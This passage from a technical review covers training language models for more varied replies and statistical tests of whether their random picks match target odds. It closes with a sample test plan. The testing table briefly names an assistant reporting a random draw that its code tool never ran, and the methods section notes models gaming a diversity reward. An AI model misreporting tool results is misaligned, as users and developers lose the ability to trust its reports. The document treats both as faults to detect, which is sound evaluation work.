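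Their main method, DARLING, uses a classifier that judges whether two replies say essentially the same thing. A reply's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other replies that differ from it. Suppose the six Elara drafts share a plot, and the Mara and Ingrid drafts each have their own. Each Elara draft differs from two of the seven others, so its quality score is multiplied by 0.29, while the Mara and Ingrid scores are multiplied by 1. Renaming Elara wouldn't raise a draft's reward if the classifier recognized the shared plot.

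Even with multiplication by quality, a poor draft can still win. An Elara draft with a quality of 0.9 would earn 0.26, but a different draft with a quality of 0.3 would earn 0.30. A minimum standard, such as the one Lanchantin and colleagues set, would prevent this. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a softer version, which passes the quality score through a gate with a threshold before the multiplication.

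Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table shows the number of different replies on NoveltyBench, the win rate on a general test judged by GPT-4o, and a creative-writing rating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model and training | Different replies out of 10 | Win rate | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original tuned model | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
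| 8B, quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| 8B, Diverse Preference Optimization | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 |
| 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| 70B, original tuned model | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| 70B, quality reward only | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1261 |
| 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1531 |

DARLING mainly prevented the smaller model from losing variety, as it would have if trained for quality alone. It made the larger model clearly more varied than before. However, the classifier used in training learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so the test measured almost exactly what the training had rewarded.

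GRPO normally also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small, unreliable differences. Including that step greatly reduced the variety of the smaller model's output, to only 3.35 different replies.

#### Methods from 2026

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents DQO, a method that measures the variety of a whole group of replies at once. It computes the determinant of a table of the similarities between all the replies. For two replies with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. In a larger group, a single exact copy makes the determinant 0.

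Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, reward a model for differences that a reader would recognize. In their method, DivLM, a language model labels each story's genre, style and tone, and the reward is highest when the labels are spread evenly across the group of stories. The reward also covers names. If Elara is the only name in six of eight drafts, each of those six shares it with five of the seven other drafts and scores (1 − 5/7)⁵, or about 0.002. A draft with a unique name scores 1.

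The researchers guarded against several ways to game the reward. A story can't improve its score by adding dozens of names, and a story without names gets the average score of those that have them. Names make up only a quarter of the reward for variety, so just renaming Elara would gain little. A story also gets no reward for variety unless it passes at least two of three quality checks: it follows the prompt, has an ending, and contains no comments about the writing itself.

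Before this reward training, they trained the base model on fiction and then added back 60% of the parameter changes that had made it an assistant. Combined with the reward training, this raised the average variety score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.378 to 0.705. Reward training alone raised it only to 0.447, probably because the model seldom wrote unusual stories for the reward to reinforce.

They also tried rewarding the distance between the stories' embeddings. The distance rose as intended, but the stories became less varied in style than the original model's.

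### Learning from answers that are already varied

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a base model without a reward. It uses more than 90 tasks that have many valid answers, such as poems, survey responses and random numbers, some for training and the rest for testing. Each training text contains a description of the task, followed by a series of answers in random order. The model learns to predict the answers but not the description.

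When the model predicts the first answer, it usually has only the description to work from, so it does best by spreading its probability over the possible answers according to how common they are. For later answers, it can also learn from the earlier ones. When the researchers instead trained the models to predict only the last answer in each series, the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts at a new task fell from 37 to 17, which supports this explanation.

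With Gemma 3 12B, the full method produced about 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with about 6 for the better of the base model and Google's tuned version. Google's version followed instructions but repeated itself, while the base model rarely gave a valid answer without examples.

Spectrum Tuning has a drawback for anyone who wants a general assistant, because the trained models performed about as well as their base models on tests of general ability and generally worse than the standard tuned versions.

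### New kinds of prompt

Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested on the same prompt in their experiment with random people, so it gives little evidence about new prompts. Their keyword experiment used new titles but the same kind of request.

GAPO is a harder test because it trained the model only to pick from lists. On eight short writing tasks, the average embedding distance between Qwen2.5 32B's replies rose from 0.20 before the training to 0.41 after it. The replies themselves look less impressive. Anschel and colleagues print ten haikus from before the training and ten from after it. The number about cherry blossoms fell from ten to three, but all ten of the later haikus still contain some form of the word "whisper". The number of printed jokes about why scientists don't trust atoms fell from ten out of ten to five out of ten.

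Gains on one set of prompts may not appear on another. Spectrum Tuning produced more distinct valid replies than the base and standard tuned models on 100 NoveltyBench prompts. On another 100 prompts, it did no better than a base model given a few example chats. Many of those prompts had exact requirements, such as answering in five words, and the trained model often failed to meet them.

DARLING's training didn't focus on creative writing, so its higher ratings there are a good sign. But a model can also vary the wrong part of a reply. When a user asked for one place to shop for a leather wallet and said they didn't need the reasoning, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long explanation.

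Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy replies as meaningfully different because they give different reasons. They also report that when the trained models repeat a random number, they vary the explanation. A new explanation for the same number doesn't help a user who wanted a random one.

Some habits may persist despite these measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that story openings and emotional arcs (the rise and fall of feeling over the plot) remained repetitive even after training meant to preserve diversity.

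### What readers think of the writing

Most of the quality scores above come from reward models or AI judges. Chung and colleagues also used human evaluators, but these were five of the paper's own authors. They compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. When the new method was compared with GPT-4o, they said the best story was in the new method's set 68% of the time and in GPT-4o's 24% of the time, and they always found the new method's set more diverse. Against ordinary preference tuning, the new method won 50% to 34% on quality, a gap that could be due to chance, and 62% to 26% on diversity.

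The evaluators read summaries, so they could judge the plots but not the prose. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained a model with the same method on their own data, only 1.7% of its stories had a proper ending. For 30 prompts, they then had three people rate sets of five stories on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DQO (determinant) | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Chung and colleagues' weighting | 1.79 | 2.95 |
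| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 |

The weighting method's poor result may reflect how Solati Dehkordi and Lampos adapted it, since the original experiments used a much larger collection of stories. Still, it shows that the method can reduce quality. The ratings also show that embedding distance can be a poor measure of the variety readers see. By that measure, the weighting method's stories were slightly more varied than DivLM's, but readers found them much less varied. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people give lower ratings for variety when the stories are bad.

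DivLM has the best evidence from human raters among these methods, but the raters didn't compare it with the original tuned model, so it's unclear whether readers would like its stories as much as that model's. People judged Spectrum Tuning's replies only for validity, and Anschel and colleagues report no reader ratings.

Two of these papers come from Meta, one from Amazon and one mainly from Midjourney. All four describe experiments on open models, so they aren't evidence that any company trains its public assistant this way.

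### Variety is not distributional calibration

A model can become more varied but worse at following stated odds. Suppose a user wants a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the model produces seven heads in a group of ten flips. A penalty based on frequency gives each heads a reward of 0.3 and each tails a reward of 0.7, so training makes tails more likely. This would push the model toward an even split, which has a total variation distance of 0.2 from the target.

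Arabi and colleagues, who train models to match stated odds, point out that GAPO's reward assumes a uniform target. Their own reward, the witness advantage, compares each outcome's frequency with its target probability. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives another reward that can aim at any chosen distribution. If an outcome has target probability q and makes up a share f of the group, the reward is

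log q − log f

If seven of ten flips are heads, heads and tails both get a reward of 0, and training doesn't change the odds. If five are heads, each heads gets 0.34 and each tails gets −0.51, so training makes heads more likely. This reward requires a value for q, which nobody can supply for every possible story.

The two goals coincide when all outcomes should be equally likely, as in GAPO's lists. They conflict when some outcomes should be more common than others, like the most popular first names in a simulated town. They also conflict when a user wants no repeats, since a well-calibrated model will sometimes repeat an outcome.

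Sorensen and colleagues are unusual in testing both. They compared models with target distributions from seven new sources, including survey answers and draws from an urn. They did this for three model families, making 21 comparisons. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning were closer to the target than the base models in 10 comparisons, about as close in 10, and farther in one. The standard tuned models were farther from the target than the base models in 20.

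Training on varied answers can therefore improve both properties, because the answers also appear in realistic proportions. But the two don't always improve together. One variant used different starting values for the special tokens that mark the parts of each training text. Its models came slightly closer to the target distributions than models trained with the standard method, but produced only 28 different valid answers in 100 attempts instead of 37.

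## Checking that the behavior holds

Anyone who uses a prompt, a tool or further training to make a model's picks fairer has to collect many replies and compare them with the target distribution to check that it worked. The basic test takes a little arithmetic and a script that can send a prompt repeatedly.

1. Write down the target distribution before collecting any replies. For "a random number from 1 to 10", each number has probability 0.1.
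2. Fix the number of draws, the model version, the prompt and the temperature, using the settings that real users will get.
3. Send the prompt in a fresh conversation each time, with memory and any stored replies turned off.
4. Save every reply in full and extract the outcome from it.
5. Label each reply as valid, a refusal or invalid, such as a 12 or a reply with no number.
6. Compare the valid outcomes with the target, and report the shares of refusals and invalid replies beside the result.

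When Arabi and colleagues evaluate models, they leave unreadable replies out of the total variation distance (TV) and report the rate of those replies separately. A tester who resends each failed request until it works will miss the refusals. The separate rate also shows when a good TV is based on only a few of the replies. The base version of Mistral 7B was the most uniform model Ansari measured for numbers from 1 to 30, with a TV of 0.061, but it had only a 2.7% chance of giving a valid answer.

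The program that extracts the outcomes can introduce its own bias. If it takes the first digit in each reply, it reads every 10 as a 1, so a perfect sampler appears to return 1 twice as often as it should and never return 10. If it takes the first whole number, it reads "From 1 to 100: 62" as 1. The tester should check about 100 replies by hand, then run an ordinary random number generator through the same code. Ansari did this with two generators and got total variation distances of 0.004 and 0.009 over 200,000 draws each.

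### Comparing the counts

The chi-square test compares the number of times each outcome appeared, O, with the number the target predicts, E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose that in 100 picks from 1 to 10, the number 7 appears 40 times and the other nine numbers share the remaining 60 evenly. Each number should have appeared 10 times. The 7s contribute (40 − 10)²/10, or 90. Each other number appeared about 6.67 times and contributes about 1.11, which makes 10 for all nine. The statistic is therefore 100. (Real counts are whole numbers, so the closest possible result is 100.2.)

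To interpret the statistic, the tester needs the degrees of freedom. This is the number of outcomes minus one, because the last count follows from the others and the total. For 9 degrees of freedom, Palomar College's *Critical Values for Chi-Square (Table)* gives 16.919 at the 5% level and 21.666 at the 1% level. A perfect sampler's statistic would exceed 16.9 in one test in 20 and reach 100 in about two tests in 10¹⁷.

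The chi-square test is unreliable when the expected counts are small. The Handbook of Biological Statistics describes 11 people with a torn knee ligament, 9 in the right knee and 2 in the left. The test gives a p-value of 0.035, which is significant at the 5% level, but an exact calculation gives 0.065, which isn't. NIST's *Chi-square goodness-of-fit test* mentions a common rule of thumb that every group should have at least five data points, so a test of numbers from 1 to 100 needs at least 500 draws. With fewer, the tester can combine numbers into groups such as 1 to 10, but this hides a preference for 42 over 43.

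### How many draws to collect

If a model gives outcome x probability p(x) instead of the target q(x), its chi-square statistic over n draws is higher than a perfect sampler's, on average, by about

n · Σₓ (p(x) − q(x))² / q(x)

With ten outcomes and a 1% significance level, this quantity must reach about 21.4 for the test to detect the fault 80% of the time. The table applies the formula to a model that picks 7 too often and picks the other nine numbers equally often.

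| True share of 7s | True TV | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 190 |
| 15% | 0.05 | 770 |
| 12% | 0.02 | 4,800 |
| 11% | 0.01 | 19,300 |

Detecting a skew half as large takes four times as many draws. Jang and colleagues send 200 requests per test, which is enough to detect a model that says 7 twice as often as it should. Zhao and colleagues send 1,000, which would usually be enough to detect a 15% share but not a 12% share.

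A tester who already suspects that the assistant picks 7 too often can compare 7 with all the other numbers combined, which cuts the draws needed to detect a 12% share from 4,800 to about 2,600. The suspicion has to come from earlier data, because some number always comes up most often, and testing a number chosen from the same results would produce false alarms.

#### Why a p-value isn't enough

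The same formula explains why p-values become extremely small in large tests. The next table shows the average statistic and corresponding p-value for a model that outputs 7 in 12% of its replies.

| Draws | Average chi-square | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 53 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100,000 | 453 | 10⁻⁹¹ |

The model is equally skewed in all three rows, with a true TV of 0.02. A test of random data from the website Fourmilab shows the same problem. The 11,468,800-byte file had an entropy of 7.999975 bits per byte, where 8 would mean that all 256 possible bytes were equally common. Yet its chi-square statistic was so high that a perfectly random source would exceed it only 0.01% of the time.

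Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 instead of the more common 0.05 so that small deviations over 1,000 draws wouldn't count as failures. But with enough draws, any fixed skew will fail the stricter threshold too. A test report should therefore include both a p-value, which helps readers judge whether chance could explain the deviation, and an effect size, such as excess TV (the measured TV minus a perfect sampler's average), which helps them judge whether a user would care.

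Excess TV, by contrast, understates small skews in small samples. With 1,000 draws, the model that outputs 7 in 12% of its replies has an average excess TV of about 0.007, although its true TV is 0.02.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. If a tester checks a perfect sampler under 20 conditions at the 1% level, there is an 18% chance that at least one test fails. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.05% here, brings the overall risk of a false alarm back to about 1%.

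### Decimals and other continuous targets

The chi-square test counts how often each outcome occurs, but decimals between 0 and 1 may never repeat. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test instead compares, for every value x, the share of draws at or below x with the share expected under the target distribution. Its statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two shares.

Jang and colleagues got 200 random decimals from GPT-4o, and none was below 0.27. Just below 0.27, the cumulative share was therefore 0 when it should have been 0.27, so D was at least 0.27. For samples of this size, the critical value at the 1% level is about 1.63/√n, or 0.115, so the model clearly failed the test.

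Comparing a model's draws with the target distribution's exact formula is better than comparing them with a second random sample. Zhao and colleagues compared each model's 1,000 draws with 1,000 from a standard software library. The library's draws are noisy too, which raises the critical value from about 0.05 to 0.07 and makes the test less sensitive.

D ignores how far the misplaced draws are from where they should be. The Wasserstein distance measures this. Baldelli and colleagues compute it by sorting the N draws from smallest to largest and comparing each with the value expected at that rank:

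W = (1/N) · Σᵢ |x₍ᵢ₎ − F⁻¹((i − 0.5)/N)|

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the draw in position i after sorting, and F⁻¹(u) is the value below which a share u of the target distribution lies. For three draws of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the expected values are 0.167, 0.5 and 0.833. The draws differ from these values by about 0.16 on average because they cluster too closely around the middle.

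The distance is in the same units as the draws, so an error of 2 is small for incomes in dollars but large for decimals between 0 and 1. To compare errors across targets, Baldelli and colleagues divide the distance by the width of the range that holds the middle 90% of the target distribution.

A single absurd reply can dominate the scaled distance. When GPT-OSS-20B was asked for draws from a distribution of whole numbers with an average of 1, one reply was about 10³¹. That reply was technically valid, because the distribution has no upper limit, but it raised the scaled distance to 1.4 × 10²⁸. By contrast, one bad draw in 1,000 can shift D by no more than 0.001. Reporting both measures, along with the largest draw, lets a reader tell one extreme reply from a general mismatch.

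### Computing the odds exactly

With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a tester can calculate the outcome distribution instead of estimating it from replies. Ansari's method works through every number in the range. For each one, it lists the spellings to score, multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each spelling, multiplies the result by the probability that the model then stops, and adds up the spellings:

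P(n) = Σ over spellings of n [ P(first token) · P(second token, given the first) · … · P(stop) ]

The calculation needs the last factor because 17 begins with 1. For example, a model that writes one digit per token might start its reply with "1" with probability 0.30. After the 1, it stops with probability 0.2 and writes a 7 with probability 0.5. After 17, it stops with probability 0.99. The probability of the answer 1 is 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the probability of 17 is 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.15. Without the stopping factor, the calculated probability of 1 would be 0.30, which includes every reply of 17.

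Ansari scored each number with and without a space in front, because many models treat these as different tokens with very different probabilities. The sum of P(n) over all valid numbers is the probability of a usable answer. Dividing each P(n) by this sum gives the distribution among usable answers. If a model's sum was below 0.10, Ansari left it out of the main analyses. This excluded the Mistral 7B base model described above.

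For numbers up to 100, the calculation takes at most 200 short passes through the model, and the result has no sampling error. A programming error could still make it wrong, so Ansari compared one result with 5,000 sampled replies from Qwen3-0.6B. The method gave the model's most likely number, 15, a probability of 57.9%, and 15 made up 58.7% of the valid replies. That check covered one model with one prompt, and Ansari recommends at least one such check for every model.

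The method has several gaps:

- It misses replies such as "Seven" or "How about 7?", as well as unusual splits, such as a "1" and a "7" in a model that has a single token for 17.
- It can't measure closed models that don't reveal their probabilities.
- It doesn't fit models that reason before they answer. Qwen3-0.6B begins its reply with a marker that opens its reasoning 99.965% of the time, so the probability of an immediate number is practically zero.

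Ansari turned off the reasoning in Qwen3 models, which isn't how they normally run. Reading the probabilities after the reasoning wouldn't solve the problem because, as Gu and colleagues point out, the number may already be settled by then. Calculating the overall probability of each number would require summing over every possible chain of thought, so the practical choice for reasoning models is to sample complete replies.

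Exact results can also differ between computers. Ansari ran many of the tests on two machines that round numbers differently, and the model's favorite number was the same on both in 96.2% of comparisons. When the top two numbers were nearly tied at a low temperature, a rounding difference could determine which one the model nearly always gave.

### Testing the order

Counting how often each value appears can't detect a predictable order. The numbers 1 to 10 written in sequence ten times have a chi-square statistic of 0, the best possible score. Anyone who tests lists, or several draws from one conversation, also has to test their order.

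Autocorrelation measures whether draws a fixed distance apart are related. For n draws with average x̄, the autocorrelation at distance k is

r(k) = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)²

The upper sum covers every pair of draws k places apart. For 100 independent draws, r(k) lies between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of cases. For the repeated sequence, r(k) is 0.48 at k = 1, because neighbors such as 3 and 4 are close in value, and 0.90 at k = 10, because each draw is paired with an identical one. Gu and colleagues used this measure to detect the repeating cycle in one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists.

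A runs test counts unbroken stretches of the same outcome. HKU (the University of Hong Kong) describes a version for zeros and ones that checks whether a sequence switches between them too quickly or too slowly. To apply it to numbers from 1 to 10, the tester labels 1 to 5 as low and 6 to 10 as high. A random list with 50 of each has 51 runs on average, give or take about 5. The sequence 1 to 10 repeated ten times has only 20. Gemini's cycle of 0, 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5, 4, 9, repeated ten times with 0 to 4 labeled low, has 80 runs, so it switches too often.

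Counting immediate repeats is even simpler and exposes the common habit of avoiding them. In 1,000 random digits, about 100 should match the digit before. For names or colors, which have no numerical order, the tester can make a table of which outcome follows which and run a chi-square test on it. Ten outcomes give 100 cells, so the test needs at least 500 pairs of neighbors, an average of five per cell. NIST's tests of random sequences also include a check for repeated patterns, based on whether the sequence can be compressed.

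Passing these tests does not show that a password is safe. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, warns that the weakest pseudo-random generators easily pass NIST's 15 tests and that the results create false confidence. For passwords and other secrets, a tester should read the code and confirm that it calls a cryptographic generator.

### Changing the conditions

A model can match one target distribution by luck. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B came within 0.02 of a 70/30 split, but its total variation distance (TV) on a fair coin was 0.41. Swapping the odds of the two answers is a quick check, since a model that favors the first answer whatever the odds will then miss the target. The table lists other changes to try.

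| What to change | Example | Fault to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Pick a number", "Give me a number" | The odds shift with the phrasing |
| Option order | Ana, Ben, Chloe; then Chloe, Ana, Ben | One position wins too often |
| Language | The same request in English, Hindi and Japanese | The picks are fair in only some languages |
| Tools | Code tool on, then off | Results repeat across sessions, or the reply claims a draw that never ran |
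| Conversation length | The same long chat before every request | A number mentioned earlier comes up too often |
| Stated or implied odds | "Red with probability 0.7"; "a bag with 7 red and 3 blue balls" | The model follows only the stated odds |
| Type of distribution | Types that training didn't cover | The model has learned only the training examples |

The tester should judge each condition separately. A model that always says heads in English and always says tails in French looks fair when the two sets of replies are combined. Shuffling the options before each request also hides a bias toward one position in the list. If a model always chooses the third name, every name wins equally often over many shuffles, but a user who submits the same list repeatedly gets the same name every time. The tester should keep each order fixed for a full set of requests or count the winning positions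 as well as the names.

To test a long conversation, the tester can copy the same chat into several fresh sessions and ask for one draw in each, which keeps the draws independent. Published tests have mostly used short prompts, so their results may not hold forty messages into a chat.

When the assistant uses a code tool, the most likely hidden fault is a fixed seed. The tester can expose it quickly by asking for a number from a wide range, such as 1 to 1,000,000, in 20 fresh sessions. If the draws are random, the chance that any two match is about 0.02%, so a single match is strong evidence of a fault. The tester should also compare each reply with the tool's log to confirm that the program ran and that the assistant reported its result.

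If a developer has trained the model to follow stated odds, the new types of distribution used for testing should include some that differ greatly from the training examples. Baldelli and colleagues, who trained models this way, used 24 types for training and kept 12 others for testing. One of the 12 was a bell curve cut off at both ends, which is closely related to a training type. Another had four separate peaks, while no training type had more than one peak inside its range. After their own training, Arabi and colleagues tested on new types, such as the highest roll of several dice. Their prompts listed the valid outcomes, which makes the task easier, so they also ran the test without the lists and found that about three quarters of the improvement from training remained.

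Arabi and colleagues tested implied odds by removing the stated probabilities and leaving only the context, such as the balls in an urn or the country of a survey respondent. The tester can calculate the target probabilities for the urn from the balls, but needs real survey data for the respondent. A mismatch with that data could mean either that the model samples badly or that it doesn't know the country's opinions.

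### Answers that must not vary

A model that has learned to spread its picks may also start to vary answers that should stay fixed. The test should include factual questions, some worded like requests for a random pick, such as "Which of these is the capital of Australia: Sydney, Canberra or Perth?" Testers should ask each question many times, with the options in different orders, and the model should give the correct answer every time.

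Requests with only one permitted outcome are another useful control. "Always output 5" should return only 5s, as it did when Jang and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o. Outcomes that a prompt gives zero probability should never appear.

General ability tests can reveal wider damage from training. Arabi and colleagues used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and IFEval, which checks whether replies follow exact instructions. They calculated a 95% interval for the original model's score by resampling the questions, then checked whether the trained model's score fell inside it. Comparing the two models question by question would be more sensitive, since both answer the same hard questions. The tests should also include math, because training models to follow stated odds harmed arithmetic more than the other abilities that Baldelli and colleagues tested.

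Small ability tests can miss real losses. If a model answers 60% of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 5-point drop could easily be chance. Baldelli and colleagues used sets of 100 questions and a statistical model that estimates the score on the full test. This reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

### Judging sameness in open-ended text

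For short answers such as cities or names, a program can standardize the spelling and count the distinct answers. Baldelli and colleagues did this with 100 replies to each of their open-ended prompts. The count can also be too high. A perfect sampler that drew 100 times from the 118 chemical elements would name about 68 different ones, so a model that named 100 would be avoiding repeats.

Checking a sample of stories or ideas requires deciding whether two texts are essentially the same. People are too slow to compare thousands of pairs, so researchers use automatic judges, which make mistakes. NoveltyBench's judge, which Baldelli and colleagues also used, disagreed with human labels on 21% of test pairs. At that rate, if a model wrote ten versions of one story, the judge would wrongly label about 9 of the 45 pairs as different.

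A tester can partly correct for these mistakes. Let m be the share of pairs that the judge calls the same, a the share of truly different pairs that it wrongly calls the same, and b the share of truly matching pairs that it wrongly calls different. The true share of matching pairs is then about

(m − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the judge labels 30% of pairs "same" and both error rates, a and b, are 21%, the true share is about 16%. To estimate a and b, two people can independently label about 200 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The pairs should come from every model in the comparison, because a judge may be less accurate on one model's style than on another's. If the two people often disagree with each other, the definition of "same" needs work before anyone concludes that the judge is at fault.

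The tester should also try the judge on pairs of texts with known answers. A story should still count as the same after its characters are renamed or it is translated. Two stories with identical first sentences but different plots should count as different. Reversing the order of the two texts shouldn't change the verdict. If a developer used one judge to reward the model during training, a different judge should grade the test, since the model may have learned the first judge's mistakes.

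Tests that measure how similar replies are should also measure their quality. Baldelli and colleagues used two different methods to train GPT-OSS-20B to follow stated odds. Its replies became more distinct, but its NoveltyBench usefulness score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 with one method and to 2.6 with the other.

### A sample test plan

This plan suits a developer who has changed an assistant and wants to know whether it now handles everyday requests for random picks. The pass marks are illustrative. There appears to be no published standard for AI assistants' random picks.

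| Test | Size | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 10 | 1,000 requests | Excess TV of at most 0.05 |
| A or B at 70/30, then with the odds swapped | 1,000 requests each | The likelier answer makes up 66% to 74% both times |
| Decimal between 0 and 1 | 1,000 requests | Kolmogorov-Smirnov D of at most 0.08 |
| New wording, option order, language, long chat, implied odds, new distribution | 500 requests each | Excess TV of at most 0.10 in every condition |
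| Lists of 100 numbers from 1 to 10 | 20 lists | Immediate repeats in 8% to 12% of neighboring pairs; an average of 47 to 54 high/low runs; pooled autocorrelation within ±0.1 at distances 1 to 10 |
| Number from 1 to 1,000,000 with a code tool | 20 fresh sessions | No repeats, and every reply matches the tool's log |
| Refusals and invalid replies | All tests above | At most 2% in each test |
| Factual questions the old version always got right | 50 questions, 10 times each | At most 5 wrong answers out of 500 |
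| MMLU, IFEval and a math test | Full tests | A drop of at most 1 point on MMLU and 3 on the others |
| Short stories | 50 prompts, 10 replies each | At most 20% of same-prompt pairs match after correction, with no drop in rated quality |

The plan takes about 8,000 requests, plus the general ability tests. An ordinary random number generator should pass the number tests nearly every time, so running one through the plan first is a good way to find mistakes in the code.

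The pass marks allow small biases. With 1,000 requests and an excess TV limit of 0.05, a model that outputs 7 in 15% of its replies will usually pass, and one that outputs it in 20% will usually fail. That may be fine for deciding who does the dishes. If someone could profit from the bias, the developer should also limit the probability of the most and least likely outcomes, because an attacker can exploit a single outcome that is too likely or too unlikely.

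Some published studies use stricter or looser thresholds. Jang and colleagues count a total variation distance above 0.20 as a failure, which is lenient because a coin that lands heads 69% of the time would pass. Zhao and colleagues require a p-value above 0.01, which becomes harder to meet as the number of draws grows.

Gambling regulators set formal rules for random number generators. *Random Number Generator (RNG)*, from AGCO, the regulator in Ontario, Canada, requires results within the 99% confidence interval on tests that include frequency, runs and serial correlation (another name for autocorrelation). The numbers must also be unpredictable, and the system must prevent anyone from working out the seeds. An assistant that draws winners when money is at stake should use a generator that meets such rules instead of picking the winners itself.

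The developer should set the pass marks before seeing any results and repeat the tests whenever the model, its standing instructions or its tools change. If the assistant fails and the developer adjusts the prompt, the next test should use fresh draws and some new wordings of the request, since a prompt tuned to pass one set of requests may fail on another.
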